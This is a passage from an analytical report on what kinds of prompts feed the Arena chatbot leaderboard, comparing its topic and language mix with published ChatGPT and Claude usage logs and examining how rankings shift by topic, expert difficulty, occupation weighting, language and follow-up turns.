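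Arena's mathematics tag covers 8,035 of the 135,634 prompts, or 5.9%. Jung and colleagues had an AI model pick out the mathematics problems with one definite, checkable answer, which left 2,773, or 2% of all prompts. They also found 1,158 prompts on disputed political or historical matters, just under 1% of the total, including 249 about China and 162 about conflicts between countries. Categories this small can matter a great deal to particular users while barely affecting an overall score.

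### How labels move the shares

In 2025, the share of prompts that Arena labelled as instruction following dropped sharply. These prompts set specific requirements for the answer, such as a word limit or a format. LMArena traced most of the drop to its switch from Llama 3 70B to DeepSeek-V3 as the AI model that assigned the labels.

The company had compared candidate models on a small set of prompts. For the correct labels, it asked four larger models for their opinions and counted a prompt as instruction following if at least two of them agreed. DeepSeek-V3 had higher *precision*, which means that more of the prompts it labelled deserved the label. It also had lower *recall*, which means that it found fewer of the prompts that deserved it. Together the two quantities determine the share that a classifier reports:

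measured share = true share × recall / precision

Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of every 1,000 prompts are instruction following. A classifier with 90% recall and 75% precision correctly labels 270 of them and wrongly labels 90 other prompts, for a reported share of 36%. A stricter classifier with 60% recall and 90% precision correctly labels 180 and wrongly labels 20, for a reported share of 20%. The reported share can therefore fall by almost half without any change in what visitors type.

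This affects Arena's category leaderboards as well as its statistics. A stricter classifier leaves a different set of battles in the instruction-following ranking, so models can move up or down without any change in their answers. Long-run charts of the prompt mix can also mislead analysts who don't know when the labels changed. The "correct" labels rest on the agreement of only two out of four AI models. Requiring three would have produced a smaller true share and changed the assessment of each candidate.

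Differences in labelling do not explain every shift in the prompt mix. Over the same period, LMArena reported substantial rises in coding and in "hard" prompts, which now make up about a third of the total, and falls in mathematics and creative writing. It compared votes from before and after 27 May 2025, when it launched a new version of the site. Caoui's two samples are a year apart and used the same labelling procedure. Between them, mathematics fell from 11.3% to 4.1% of English battles and writing from 23.3% to 14.1%, while practical guidance nearly doubled to 19.0%. Coding hardly changed. The mix of prompts behind Arena's scores seems to have changed considerably within a year, even though the scores appear on one continuous scale.

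The counts also depend on whether they cover votes or sessions. Since the redesign, visitors can continue a conversation after voting, and the longest such session in the released data had 118 votes. LMArena used only the first vote of each session for its topic and language statistics, so that a visitor with a long session wouldn't be counted many times. The leaderboard uses all votes, including the roughly 30% that are not the first in their session.

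The mix that LMArena describes may therefore differ from the mix that determines the scores. If a quarter of sessions concerned coding and averaged 2 votes each, while the rest averaged 1.3, coding would supply 34% of the votes. People debugging a program may well exchange more messages with the models than people asking for a country's capital. Caoui and Jung and colleagues counted every vote in the release, so their figures are closer in this respect to the mix behind the ranking.

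### Languages

Language is easier to measure, and the counts agree better. In January 2024, Chiang and colleagues reported that 77% of conversations since the launch had been in English, 5% in Chinese, and less than 2% in each other language. Caoui puts the English share at 54.3% in the summer of 2024 and 52.5% in the spring and summer of 2025. LMArena says slightly more than half were in English after the redesign.

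English's share of prompts fell early and then held fairly steady. The 77% is an average over the site's first nine months, so the share may already have been falling by the end of that period. Some of the difference could also come from how Arena chose the votes it released in 2024. A programme that uses only English prompts now excludes nearly half of the traffic, which is a real limitation of Caoui's topic shares.

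Arena often mentions that its users write in more than 100 languages. The count in January 2024 was 149, but a language needs only one conversation to be counted. The 147 languages other than English and Chinese made up about 18% of 243,000 conversations, an average of roughly 300 each over nine months. Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese accounted for much of that, so many languages must have had only a few conversations. The site has grown enormously since then, so the absolute numbers will be far higher now.

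The language of a prompt is also a weak guide to where its writer lives. Many people in India, Nigeria or the Netherlands write to chatbots in English, and programmers everywhere may do so out of habit. The fall in the English share suggests that the audience has become more international, but it doesn't show which countries are over- or under-represented.

### Greetings, riddles and repeats

Some visitors ask questions they don't need answered, just to see how the models respond. The most famous is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Many models got this wrong for a long time because they process text in tokens, not letter by letter. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of the question in the 2025 votes. Another popular question is whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. Decimal comparisons were common enough to form one of the 400 clusters.

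Lambert noticed similar oddities among the 64 largest clusters of the 2024 count. One consisted of puzzles about how many apples are left after someone eats some, and another of puzzles about what day it is. Visitors also asked the models what they were, apparently to guess their names before voting. Two role-play clusters, one a romance about a character called Jessica, seemed to him to come from people who just wanted a free chatbot.

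Nobody seems to have measured what share of Arena's prompts are puzzles or tests. Jung and colleagues include puzzles in one of their categories but give no percentage for it. The strawberry question makes up 0.15% of the votes they analysed, and the more than 1,000 bare greetings make up at least 0.7%. Together they make up less than 1%, but they are only the easiest repeated prompts to find.

A better estimate would have to define what counts as a test, which is hard because a test often looks like an ordinary request. A chemist who asks for an explanation of catalysis may want to learn something or may be checking whether the model gets it right. The prompt is worded the same either way, so no classifier that sees only the prompt can tell the two apart. Checking is probably more common on a site built for comparing models than elsewhere.

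Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers repeated prompts in 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. The operators used embeddings to measure each prompt's similarity to earlier prompts, on a scale where 1 means identical. They counted pairs that scored 0.7 or more as duplicates, a threshold they chose after checking examples by hand. About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on any previous day. Fewer than 1% matched a question from a popular benchmark.

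The duplicates were mostly greetings, well-known test questions, and prompts that the same person submitted several times. Variations on "hi" in different languages made up 2.1% of the data. Test questions came in bursts. In the week of 8 August 2024, for example, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, the share of new prompts fell noticeably, and many of the repeats were about strawberries.

Many other duplicates came from visitors who asked a question, voted, and then put the same question to two new models. The operators first state that 65% of prompts had appeared before, counting same-day repeats, but then say that removing one person's same-day repeats raises the share of unique prompts "from 65% to 80%". Only the second statement fits their other numbers. If 65 of every 100 prompts are unique, 35 are duplicates, and the operators attribute 60% of duplicates, or 21 prompts, to the same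 user. Removing those leaves 79 prompts, of which 65, or 82%, are unique. If 65 of every 100 were duplicates instead, the same calculation would give 57%.

Jung and colleagues worry that greetings and repeated test questions distort the rankings. The danger is smaller on the live leaderboard, because Arena limits how often the most repeated prompts can count, than in the released votes they analysed, which still contain many of them. But some repeats may not be a flaw. If ordinary users often open a conversation with "hello", a representative set of prompts should include many greetings.

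The freshness figure is relevant to a different concern, that developers could train a model on the questions in advance. New prompts make that harder, but they can still have the same mix of topics as the old ones. For example, a thousand questions about different bugs would all count as fresh even though they are all about programming.

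## Usage logs: how arena prompts compare with ordinary chatbot use

Whether Arena prompts are unusual depends on what people ask chatbots elsewhere. The best counts for comparison come from the companies that run the chatbots, because they have full logs of what their users type. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures from their logs, and the mix of requests differs greatly between the two.

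### ChatGPT's consumer messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classifies a random sample of messages sent to ChatGPT between May 2024 and June 2025. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the study, and most of the team worked at OpenAI. *What ChatGPT Users Want* gives the sample size as 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations. By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, and Chatterji and colleagues argue that such a large group should represent the average chatbot user better than the users in earlier logs did.

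The researchers did not read the messages themselves but used an AI model to classify each one into one of 24 topics, with up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. The team then combined the topics into broader groups. Recipes, for example, count as seeking information, while health advice and tutoring count as practical guidance. To check the model's labels, the team compared them with people's labels for messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. According to Deming, a Harvard economist who worked on the study, people's labels matched the model's more often than they matched each other's. That is reassuring about the model, but it also means the boundaries between topics are vague enough that labelling alone could produce a gap of a few percentage points.

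Practical guidance made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%, together nearly 80%. Computer programming made up 4.2%, less than half the share of tutoring (10.2%). The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

The study excludes business, enterprise and education accounts, as well as the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. The sample also omits people who were logged out, under 18 or banned, and those who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations. Programmers probably make up a larger share of the excluded traffic than of the sample, and many of them also use other companies' coding tools. The 4.2% figure for programming is therefore a good estimate for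 consumer ChatGPT messages but too low for AI use as a whole.

### What has changed since 2025

OpenAI now updates these figures on a public site called Signals. According to the company's guide to the data, each month's figures come from 100,000 messages, and the classifier uses the same instructions as in the original study. OpenAI also adds a little random noise to protect privacy. The latest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. It still excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the company acknowledges that this probably under-represents business and technical uses.

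The same three topics still lead in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August. Deming puts their combined share at about 75% and coding at under 5%. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) shows that the balance between work and other uses continued along its earlier trend in the first three months of the year. The main change is in multimedia, such as making or analysing images, which reached 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image model in April. Arena ranks image models separately, so a fair target for its text leaderboard would exclude those messages. That would raise every other share by about a twelfth, taking coding from 4.2% to roughly 4.6%.

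Work messages may be a better target for an employer choosing a model, though most of those studied in *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) concerned generic tasks that many jobs share, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings. The paper classified more than 800,000 work-related messages from ChatGPT users in the United States who worked in eight fields, including law, finance and engineering, and whose occupations OpenAI could link to their accounts. Generic tasks made up 61.5% of the messages, tasks typical of the user's own occupation made up 21.8%, and tasks typical of other occupations made up 16.8%.

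Even a ranking for lawyers should include many prompts that have nothing to do with law. Engineering tasks made up 7.4% of messages from people in other occupations, so Arena's occupational tags are weak evidence of its visitors' jobs. The sample doesn't represent all workers, since it includes only people linked to a ChatGPT Business account and no one in fields such as construction or nursing.

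### Claude and automated requests

Computing makes up a much larger share of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) puts tasks typical of computing and mathematical occupations at roughly 30% of Claude use, although those occupations account for only 4% of US jobs. Anthropic uses an AI model to match conversations to a US government list of job tasks, so a student's request for help with a programming exercise can count as computing.

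The same report also sorts conversations by what Claude produced. By this measure, code and other technical work made up only about a sixth of conversations. Written pieces such as documents and presentations made up about a third, as did conversational answers such as explanations and guidance. The two measures differ partly because a question about software counts as a computing task, but its output is an explanation. They may also cover different products, since the count of outputs excludes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the 30% figure seems to apply to Claude use more generally.

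Claude's mix of uses has moved somewhat closer to ChatGPT's. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on the company's chat site, Claude.ai, between November 2025 and February 2026. New users were more likely than established ones to have personal conversations. Coursework accounted for another 12% in February, so just over half of all conversations were outside paid work, compared with nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT messages. Computing tasks still made up 35% of conversations on the site. That share had fallen since the previous August, while computing's share of API requests had risen.

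Deming concludes from reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that people use the three companies' chatbots almost identically, and that the important difference is between chatbots and agents. This fits the everyday uses the logs have in common, but it is too strong for coding, where even the lower of Anthropic's two measures is about four times ChatGPT's 4.2%.

API traffic differs even more from Arena prompts. According to The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's 2025 data, businesses used the API for tasks such as software development, writing marketing copy and processing job applications, and most let Claude complete whole tasks with little human oversight. By February 2026, the share of API traffic from programs that draft sales emails or monitor financial markets had at least doubled. Shares of API traffic are hard to compare with shares of chat traffic because Claude Code splits a programming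 job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task.

### Arena, ChatGPT and Claude side by side

The table uses Caoui's topic shares for Arena because they follow OpenAI's classification scheme. The Claude column is only a rough match. Anthropic categorizes conversations by their output, so the table counts "explanations" as information-seeking and "guidance" as practical guidance.

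| | Arena | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 13.1%; about 30% on a broader definition | 4.2% | About a sixth by output; about 30% by occupation |
| Writing | 14.1% | 28.1% | About a third |
| Information-seeking | 40.5% | 21.3% | 17% |
| Practical guidance | 19.0% | 28.3% | 11% |
| Language | 52.5% of votes in English | Under half of users write mainly in English | Not reported |
| Unit | Vote | Message | Conversation |
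| Period | April–July 2025 | May 2024–June 2025; language, June 2026 | Spring 2026 |

The shares can change considerably depending on whether conversations, messages or tokens are counted. A long conversation counts once in Anthropic's figures, but it has many chances to enter a sample of messages. Counting tokens would favour coding even more. In work conversations with Claude, building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation uses about a fifth as many. In a hypothetical log with one app conversation for every nine explanations, the apps would make up 10% of conversations but about 63% of tokens.

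The coding gap between Arena and ChatGPT is too large for these differences to explain. If coding made up 13.1% of ChatGPT conversations but only 4.2% of messages, coding conversations would need to have, on average, fewer than a third as many messages as the rest. Data from Claude suggest that coding conversations are longer than others, since work conversations on tasks from the best-paid occupations, which include programming, had about 1.5 times as many turns as those on tasks from the worst-paid. For mislabelling to explain the gap, with coding actually making up 13.1% of messages, the classifier would have to miss about two-thirds of coding messages, even if it never labelled anything else as coding.

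Differences in date don't explain the gap either. In mid-2024, technical help, which combines programming, calculation and data analysis, made up nearly 12% of ChatGPT messages, while coding and mathematics together made up about 25% of English battles on Arena. A year later, technical help had fallen to about 5% and Arena's share to about 17%. The two classification schemes may define mathematics slightly differently, but Arena's share was at least double ChatGPT's in both years.

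The gap in writing between ChatGPT and Arena is smaller than it looks in the table, but it has been stable. ChatGPT's 28.1% is an average over a period in which writing fell from 34% of messages to 24%. Arena's share fell by about as much over roughly the same period, so the gap was about ten points at both the start and end. Caoui covers only English prompts and so may miss some translation requests, which OpenAI's scheme counts as writing. Translation made up 4.5% of ChatGPT messages, and without it writing would still be around 20%.

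The difference in information-seeking is less certain because many messages fall between that category and practical guidance. Asking which vaccinations a trip requires is information-seeking, while asking for help planning the trip is practical guidance. Combining the two categories cuts the gap from 19 points to 10, with 59.5% for Arena and 49.6% for ChatGPT. Some of the remaining gap may come from questions that visitors ask only to test the models.

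The logs show no clear difference between Arena and ChatGPT in the share of English. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, and nearly half of Arena's votes in 2025 were on prompts in other languages. The first figure counts people and the second counts votes, so the comparison could easily hide a difference of several points. The mix of other languages may differ more. After English, the most common languages on ChatGPT are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, while in Arena's early data they were Chinese, Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese. Some of that difference may arise because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in every country. The early Arena figures are also nearly three years old.

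An analyst reweighting Arena's votes would therefore lower the weight of a coding vote to about a third to match ChatGPT's mix of uses, but raise it to slightly more than one to match Claude's, measured by output.

### An early map of the skew

Researchers had noticed Arena's technical leaning before OpenAI published its counts. Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) built *MixEval*, a benchmark with an answer key, to resemble what people ask in real life. They trained a language model to find questions and requests in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected about 2 million. They then matched a selection of these with the most similar questions from existing benchmarks.

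To see how other sets of prompts compared, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts from most of the sets, and 200 each from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, which are smaller. They mapped embeddings of these prompts in two dimensions, with similar topics close together. They then divided the map into 16 regions and asked GPT-4 to summarise 100 prompts from each. The regions near the bottom held everyday subjects such as social interactions, and those near the top held programming and mathematics.

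Two sets of prompts from Arena's website were more technical than both the web questions and ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. Arena-Hard was even more technical, which Ni and colleagues attributed to its procedure for selecting difficult prompts.

The map's result agrees in direction with the later logs, but it is weaker evidence because it shows where prompts lie without giving a percentage for any topic. The web questions are also a doubtful standard for chatbot use, because people write differently on a web page than to a chatbot that can answer at once. Ni and colleagues suggest that ShareGPT resembled the web questions because ChatGPT had about 100 million users, compared with 100,000 to 200,000 for the Arena sets. But ShareGPT contains only conversations people thought worth sharing, so ChatGPT's large user base doesn't make those conversations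 a fair sample. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that the web questions, ShareGPT or both may differ somewhat from real use.

Scores on MixEval had a correlation of 0.93 with Arena's, and a harder version reached 0.96, even though its questions came from a less technical mix. Arena's technical skew evidently did not greatly change the overall order of models in 2024. But a high correlation across models of very different strength still allows many reversals among models with similar scores, which are the ones a buyer is most likely to be choosing between.

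### Arena's defence of its prompts

Arena's operators maintain that their prompts reflect how people use AI. Most of the prompts are new, and many of the people who type them presumably want the answer. Despite the skew they found, Ni and colleagues prefer Arena to fixed benchmarks because it keeps collecting fresh requests from real users. This is a good answer to the charge that the prompts are artificial, since the handful of researchers who wrote MT-Bench could not have thought of most of what people ask on Arena.

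Arena could also argue that no usage log represents all chatbot use. ChatGPT's figures omit much professional use, and Claude attracts programmers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies' published analyses often answer the companies' own questions, and that public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. The mix of topics also changes from day to day, even for a single chatbot. Personal conversations make up about 35% of conversations with Claude on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common around the US filing deadline in April as on an average day in May.

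These points are true, and they mean that no single set of weights is correct. But they don't show that Arena's mix of prompts is close to ordinary use. A prompt can be new, sincere and useful to the person who typed it, and still come from a group with a much higher share of programmers than there is among chatbot users in general.

The logs also suggest that uncertainty about which chatbot users Arena should represent can't fully explain its skew toward coding. Arena's coding share lies between ChatGPT's and Claude's, so some blend of the two would match it. With shares of 13.1% for Arena, 4.2% for ChatGPT and a sixth for Claude, about 70% of that blend would have to come from Claude. Deming cites estimates of roughly 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and 245 million monthly users for Claude. The calculation mixes messages with conversations, and Claude's users may each send more than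 ChatGPT's, but they would have to send many times more to make up 70% of the blend.

No mix of ChatGPT and Claude use would match Arena's share of writing prompts, because that share, 14.1%, is lower than either chatbot's. The comparison with Claude is loose because Anthropic's writing category is broader than OpenAI's, but this doesn't affect the ten-point gap between Arena and ChatGPT. Privacy may be one reason for Arena's lower share. Requests to edit or critique text users supplied made up 10.6% of ChatGPT messages, and people may hesitate to paste a work report or a personal letter into a site that has publicly released some visitors' conversations.

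## Reanalysis of votes: rankings by topic, difficulty and turn

Arena's surplus of technical prompts affects its ranking only if models' relative performance varies by type of request. Analysts can check this by ranking the models again using only the votes on one slice, such as web design or expert questions, and comparing the result with the full ranking. They have found large differences between slices. Most slices are too small to shift the overall scores much, but the top scores are so close that small shifts can still change the order.

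### Rankings by topic

Jung and colleagues sorted their 135,634 votes into 53 mid-level topics and ranked the models within each topic by the share of battles they won, leaving out ties. They then computed the rank correlation between each topic's ranking and the overall one. This correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was lowest for data processing and analysis (0.60), web front ends (0.70), and simple queries and quick facts (0.76). Both technical and everyday topics appear at each end of this range, so the share of programming in a set of prompts is a poor guide to how much its ranking will differ from Arena's. A company whose programmers mostly manage servers would lose little by using the overall list, but the list would be less suitable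 for a company whose programmers clean up spreadsheets.

The most visible difference in the data-processing list is where Claude models rank. None of the dataset's eight Claude models is in the overall top 20, but three reach the top five for data processing. The researchers prompted an AI model to explain why voters had preferred Claude's answers, and its explanations consistently cited correctness and precision in handling structured data. That is plausible, but the voters left no reasons. The ranking uses plain win rates without style control, which may partly explain why Claude does so poorly overall.

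Chance accounts for some of the disagreement between topics. An average topic has about 2,560 votes, or 1,860 without ties. That leaves roughly 70 battles for each of the 53 models, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on a win rate. Jung and colleagues smoothed the win rates to limit this problem. They also regrouped the prompts using different numbers of clusters. For 86% of prompts, the runs agreed on whether the prompt belonged to the topics that diverged most or least from the overall list.

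Some individual results are far too strong to be luck. The model minimax-m1 ranks 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30. Its win rate there is more than eight standard errors above its win rate on everything else. Among the roughly 2,800 combinations of 53 models and 53 topics, chance alone would produce about eight differences larger than three standard errors, but almost never one as large as eight standard errors. Mathematics makes up only about 6% of Arena's prompts, so this strength barely affects the model's overall score.

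### Weights chosen by the user

Jung and colleagues think the people who use a leaderboard should decide how much each topic counts, and they built an interactive tool for this. Users select the relevant topics from a tree and give each one a weight. They can open sample prompts to check that a topic contains what its name suggests. After every change, the tool recalculates the ranking and shows each model's win rate in each selected topic, with darker or lighter colours for unusually good or bad results.

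The paper illustrates the tool with an invented team building a tutoring app for teenagers. The team drops the software topics, keeps the school subjects, removes material that is too advanced, and gives extra weight to explanations suited to the audience. It ends up with two candidate models, one stronger in mathematics and physics and the other more consistent across subjects, a choice that a single score would have hidden.

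The researchers tested the tool with ten people with experience developing or evaluating AI models, including engineers, a credit analyst and a university lecturer. They concluded that it helped participants interpret the leaderboard more critically. A study of ten people can show that the tool is usable, but not that it helps people choose better models. Each topic the user removes also leaves fewer battles to rank models on, and the remaining votes still come from Arena's visitors, not from teenagers or their teachers.

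### Which changes survive the uncertainty

Avelar Menendez and colleagues analysed the same votes with more attention to chance. They calculated 95% intervals for the ranks of ten well-known chat models under each of ten of Arena's own tags, such as code, mathematics, creativity and specificity. They used their contextual model, in which each tag raises or lowers each chat model's strength.

In their most dramatic example, Qwen-Max's estimated rank falls from 4th to 10th when a prompt has the specificity tag, but the interval is 1st to 8th without the tag and 6th to 10th with it. Qwen-Max could be 7th in both cases, so these intervals don't establish a fall, though they don't rule one out. The starting rank is also an estimate for prompts with none of the ten tags, which are unusual, rather than a rank from the ordinary leaderboard.

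Other changes are much clearer. The table includes two tag combinations that the researchers built to resemble realistic requests. "Complex coding" combines code, complexity, domain knowledge, problem solving, real-world use and technical accuracy, while "creative" combines creativity, creative writing, real-world use and specificity.

| Model | From | To | Do the intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
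| Qwen-Max | No tags: 4th (1–8) | Specificity: 10th (6–10) | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Code: 4th (1–8) | Domain knowledge: 9th (7–10) | Yes |
| Grok-4 | Creativity: 1st (1–2) | Problem solving: 9th (6–10) | No |
| Qwen-Max | Complex coding: 2nd (1–3) | Creative: 9th (4–10) | No |
| Grok-4 | Complex coding: 10th (10) | Creative: 1st (1) | No |

Grok-4 goes from last place to first, and each interval contains only one rank. The combined results depend on the assumption that tag effects are additive, but the single-tag results for Grok-4 are in the same direction.

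For every model except Grok-4 and Qwen-Max, the intervals under any two single tags overlap. ChatGPT-4o's estimated rank is between 1st and 4th under all ten tags, and Amazon Nova Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are always between 7th and 10th. The votes therefore support a stable division into stronger and weaker models, except that Grok-4 and Qwen-Max are specialists that move between the groups.

### Expert prompts

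Votes can also be split by prompt difficulty. In November 2025, LMArena launched Arena Expert, a ranking based only on the 5.5% of prompts that it tags as expert. DeepSeek-V3 assigns the tag based on the prompt alone, without the answers. About seven in ten expert prompts also belong to Arena's older category of "hard" prompts, which uses seven criteria. The rest are typically advanced questions on non-technical subjects.

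Model scores are further apart on expert prompts than on all prompts or hard prompts. Scores tend to spread out by chance when there are few votes, so LMArena drew 20 random samples from all prompts and 20 from hard prompts, each with as many votes as the expert category. The top 30 models spanned 84 points on expert prompts, compared with an average of 66 on hard prompts and 56 on all prompts. The first model would beat the thirtieth 62% of the time on expert prompts and 58% of the time on all prompts.

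The order of models also changes between general and expert prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares style-controlled scores on both for 139 models, as of 1 December 2025. In the general ranking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were practically tied, at 1460 and 1465 points. On expert prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 led by 1545 to 1440, which corresponds to winning about 65% of battles.

These figures also show that a large difference on a small share of prompts can disappear from an overall score. If the general scores cover all prompts and predict direct contests accurately, Opus 4.5 would win about 48% of battles on non-expert prompts. Removing every expert prompt would only widen Grok's general lead from 5 points to about 11. But because the general scores are so close, the two models would tie if expert prompts made up 10% instead of 5.5%, and Opus would lead with any larger share.

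In the same analysis, LMArena subtracted each model's general score from its expert score. The median difference was +15 points for "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and −9 for the others. There were many exceptions. The version of Opus 4.5 without extended thinking gained 85 points, more than any other model in the comparison and more than its thinking version. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained 14 to 40 points, while its smaller open-weight Gemma models lost 33 to 70.

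Some of this may reflect subject matter rather than difficulty. Mathematics is the second most common subject among expert prompts, after software, whereas writing is second among all prompts. A model that gains on expert prompts may handle hard questions well, or it may just be good at mathematics. LMArena could separate the two by comparing expert and ordinary prompts within one subject, though each comparison would then rest on fewer votes.

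### Agreement with GDPval

LMArena compared its Expert ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of economically valuable work that relies on human experts and deliberately balances occupations. Closely matching versions of five models appear in both. GDPval ranks them in the order Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-4o. The Expert ranking differs only in placing Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of GPT-5, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. LMArena calls this strong alignment and takes it as a sign that automatic tagging of ordinary traffic can approximate a carefully curated test.

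LMArena doesn't know whether GDPval tested Opus 4.1 with or without extended thinking, and the correlation of 0.9 is based on the version with it. The version without it ranks below both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on expert prompts, and using that version would reduce the correlation to 0.6. Those three models are within five points of each other, with margins of error of 12 to 17 points, so their order could easily be different in another sample of votes.

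The agreement with GDPval also does not show that the expert filter made the ranking more realistic. Arena's (2026) full text ranking for 22 November 2026 puts Opus 4.1 with thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 in the same order as the Expert list, so the ordinary mix of prompts would have agreed with GDPval about as well on these four models.

### Equal weight for eight occupations

LMArena also reweighted the votes from its eight largest occupational categories, which include software, writing, business, law and medicine, so that each category contributed equally. Software, with about 28% of all prompts, counted no more than law and government. The company left out the 15 smaller categories because weighting them equally would have made the scores too noisy.

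Gemini 2.5 Pro, which LMArena calls the best "generalist", came first with 1450 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking (1445), o3 (1441) and GPT-5 (1440). The evidence for its first place is weak, because the margins of error for the top two are 5 and 7 points. The margin for the difference between them is therefore about 9 points, nearly twice the 5-point gap.

LMArena did not print the ordinary scores beside this table, so only the overall spread can be compared, not individual places. The top 30 models spanned about 60 points on the ordinary leaderboard of that date and 42 in the equal-weight table. Balancing the occupations brought the leading models closer together, as expected if part of several models' lead or deficit came from a dominant category. Claude models led in software and mathematics at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro led in writing and science, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and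 o3 scored highly in medicine.

The equal-weight and Expert tables come from the same post, and comparing them shows how much depends on which prompts count.

| Model | Rank with eight occupations weighted equally | Rank on expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 2 |
| o3 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 5 | 1 |
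| GPT-4.5 | 6 | 28 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 7 | Below 30 |

GPT-4.5's expert score has a margin of error of 24 points, so its exact rank on expert prompts means little. But ChatGPT-4o's absence from the expert top 30 is consistent with the losses of older GPT-4 models on expert prompts in the December data.

Weighting the eight categories equally is a useful check on the influence of software, but it doesn't make the ranking representative of any known population. Few people or companies divide their requests evenly between law, medicine, entertainment and five other fields. The categories were also included because they were common on Arena, so the site's visitors still influenced which ones were used.

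### A ranking for any prompt

All these methods need enough votes in each slice. Frick and colleagues try to avoid this requirement with Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which predicts each model's strength from the text of a prompt. They took an ordinary language model and replaced its final layer, which normally chooses the next word, with one that outputs these strengths. Once trained on Arena's votes, the system can rank all the models for a new prompt without collecting any answers from them.

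The researchers tested Prompt-to-Leaderboard's predictions on 41,507 battles not used in its training. Arena's average scores predicted the votes somewhat better than treating every outcome as equally likely, and Prompt-to-Leaderboard's improvement over the average scores was several times larger. Many of the 34 popular models in the test were similar in overall strength, which limited how well average scores could predict the votes. Still, for models like these, the prompt seems to contain more information about which model will win than the leaderboard does.

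A live experiment in January 2025 gives the clearest measure of how useful these prompt-specific rankings are. The researchers entered a router on Arena as a single model. It sent each visitor's prompt to whichever of 34 existing models Prompt-to-Leaderboard ranked highest for that prompt. The best version of the router scored 1389, 25 points more than the strongest single model available to it, an experimental version of Gemini. The router's lowest category score was 51 points higher than that model's lowest. The router sent many mathematics prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to Gemini.

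A 25-point advantage means beating the best single model about 54% of the time. The same gap separates first place from eighth on Arena's list of November 2026. The advantage understates how much the best choice varies between prompts, because a perfect router would have gained more.

The system combines its predictions for a set of prompts into one ranking. Frick and colleagues compared these rankings with rankings from actual votes on Chinese prompts and on mathematics. The predicted rankings came close to the vote-based ones after 100 to 250 prompts, whereas a conventional ranking needs thousands of votes. A company could therefore supply a few hundred of its employees' requests and get a ranking for its own mix of requests.

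Chinese and mathematics are both large categories with many examples in the training data, so this test is less informative about rare requests. A test on LiveBench, a benchmark of 1,000 questions with definite answers, is more encouraging, because the router outscored every individual model in its pool on questions that did not come from Arena. Prompt-to-Leaderboard may be the best available way to adapt Arena's data to another mix of requests, though it still predicts how Arena's voters would judge the answers.

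### Rankings by language

Arena publishes separate rankings for several languages, but the non-English rankings often have too few votes to identify the best model. In LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the French ranking for 21 December has 52,096 votes for 178 models. A Baidu model is first, with 179 votes and a margin of error of 47 points. According to the published rank spreads, its true position could be anywhere from 1st to 38th, and the second model's anywhere from 1st to 27th.

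The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. To reduce the Baidu model's margin from 47 points to 5, Arena would need nearly 16,000 French votes on that model, about 88 times as many as it has. A French-speaking buyer can use the list to rule out weak models, but not to choose between the leading ones.

Rankings for narrow categories of English prompts have a milder form of the same problem. In Arena's 2026 ranking for hard prompts in English, the leading model had 1,022 votes and could have been anywhere from 1st to 13th. The fourth-placed model had more than 24,000 votes and a margin of error of 5 points, but it could have been anywhere from 1st to 10th because many rivals had similar scores.

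Even with enough votes, differences between language rankings would be hard to interpret. People who write to Arena in French may ask less about code, or more about schoolwork, than people who write in English. A model could then rank higher on the French list without writing better French. Separating the effect of topic from that of language would require comparing the same topics across languages, which would divide an already small number of votes further.

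### Follow-up turns

A vote's position in a conversation also affects the scores. When a visitor votes and then asks a follow-up question, the site draws two new models and gives both the answer that won the previous round. After a tie, each new model receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen. These later votes, about 30% of the total, also count towards the leaderboard.

LMArena calculated scores from first votes only and compared them with scores from all votes. Every Gemini model scored lower when follow-ups counted. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 also fell noticeably, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick rose. ChatGPT-4o's score hardly changed.

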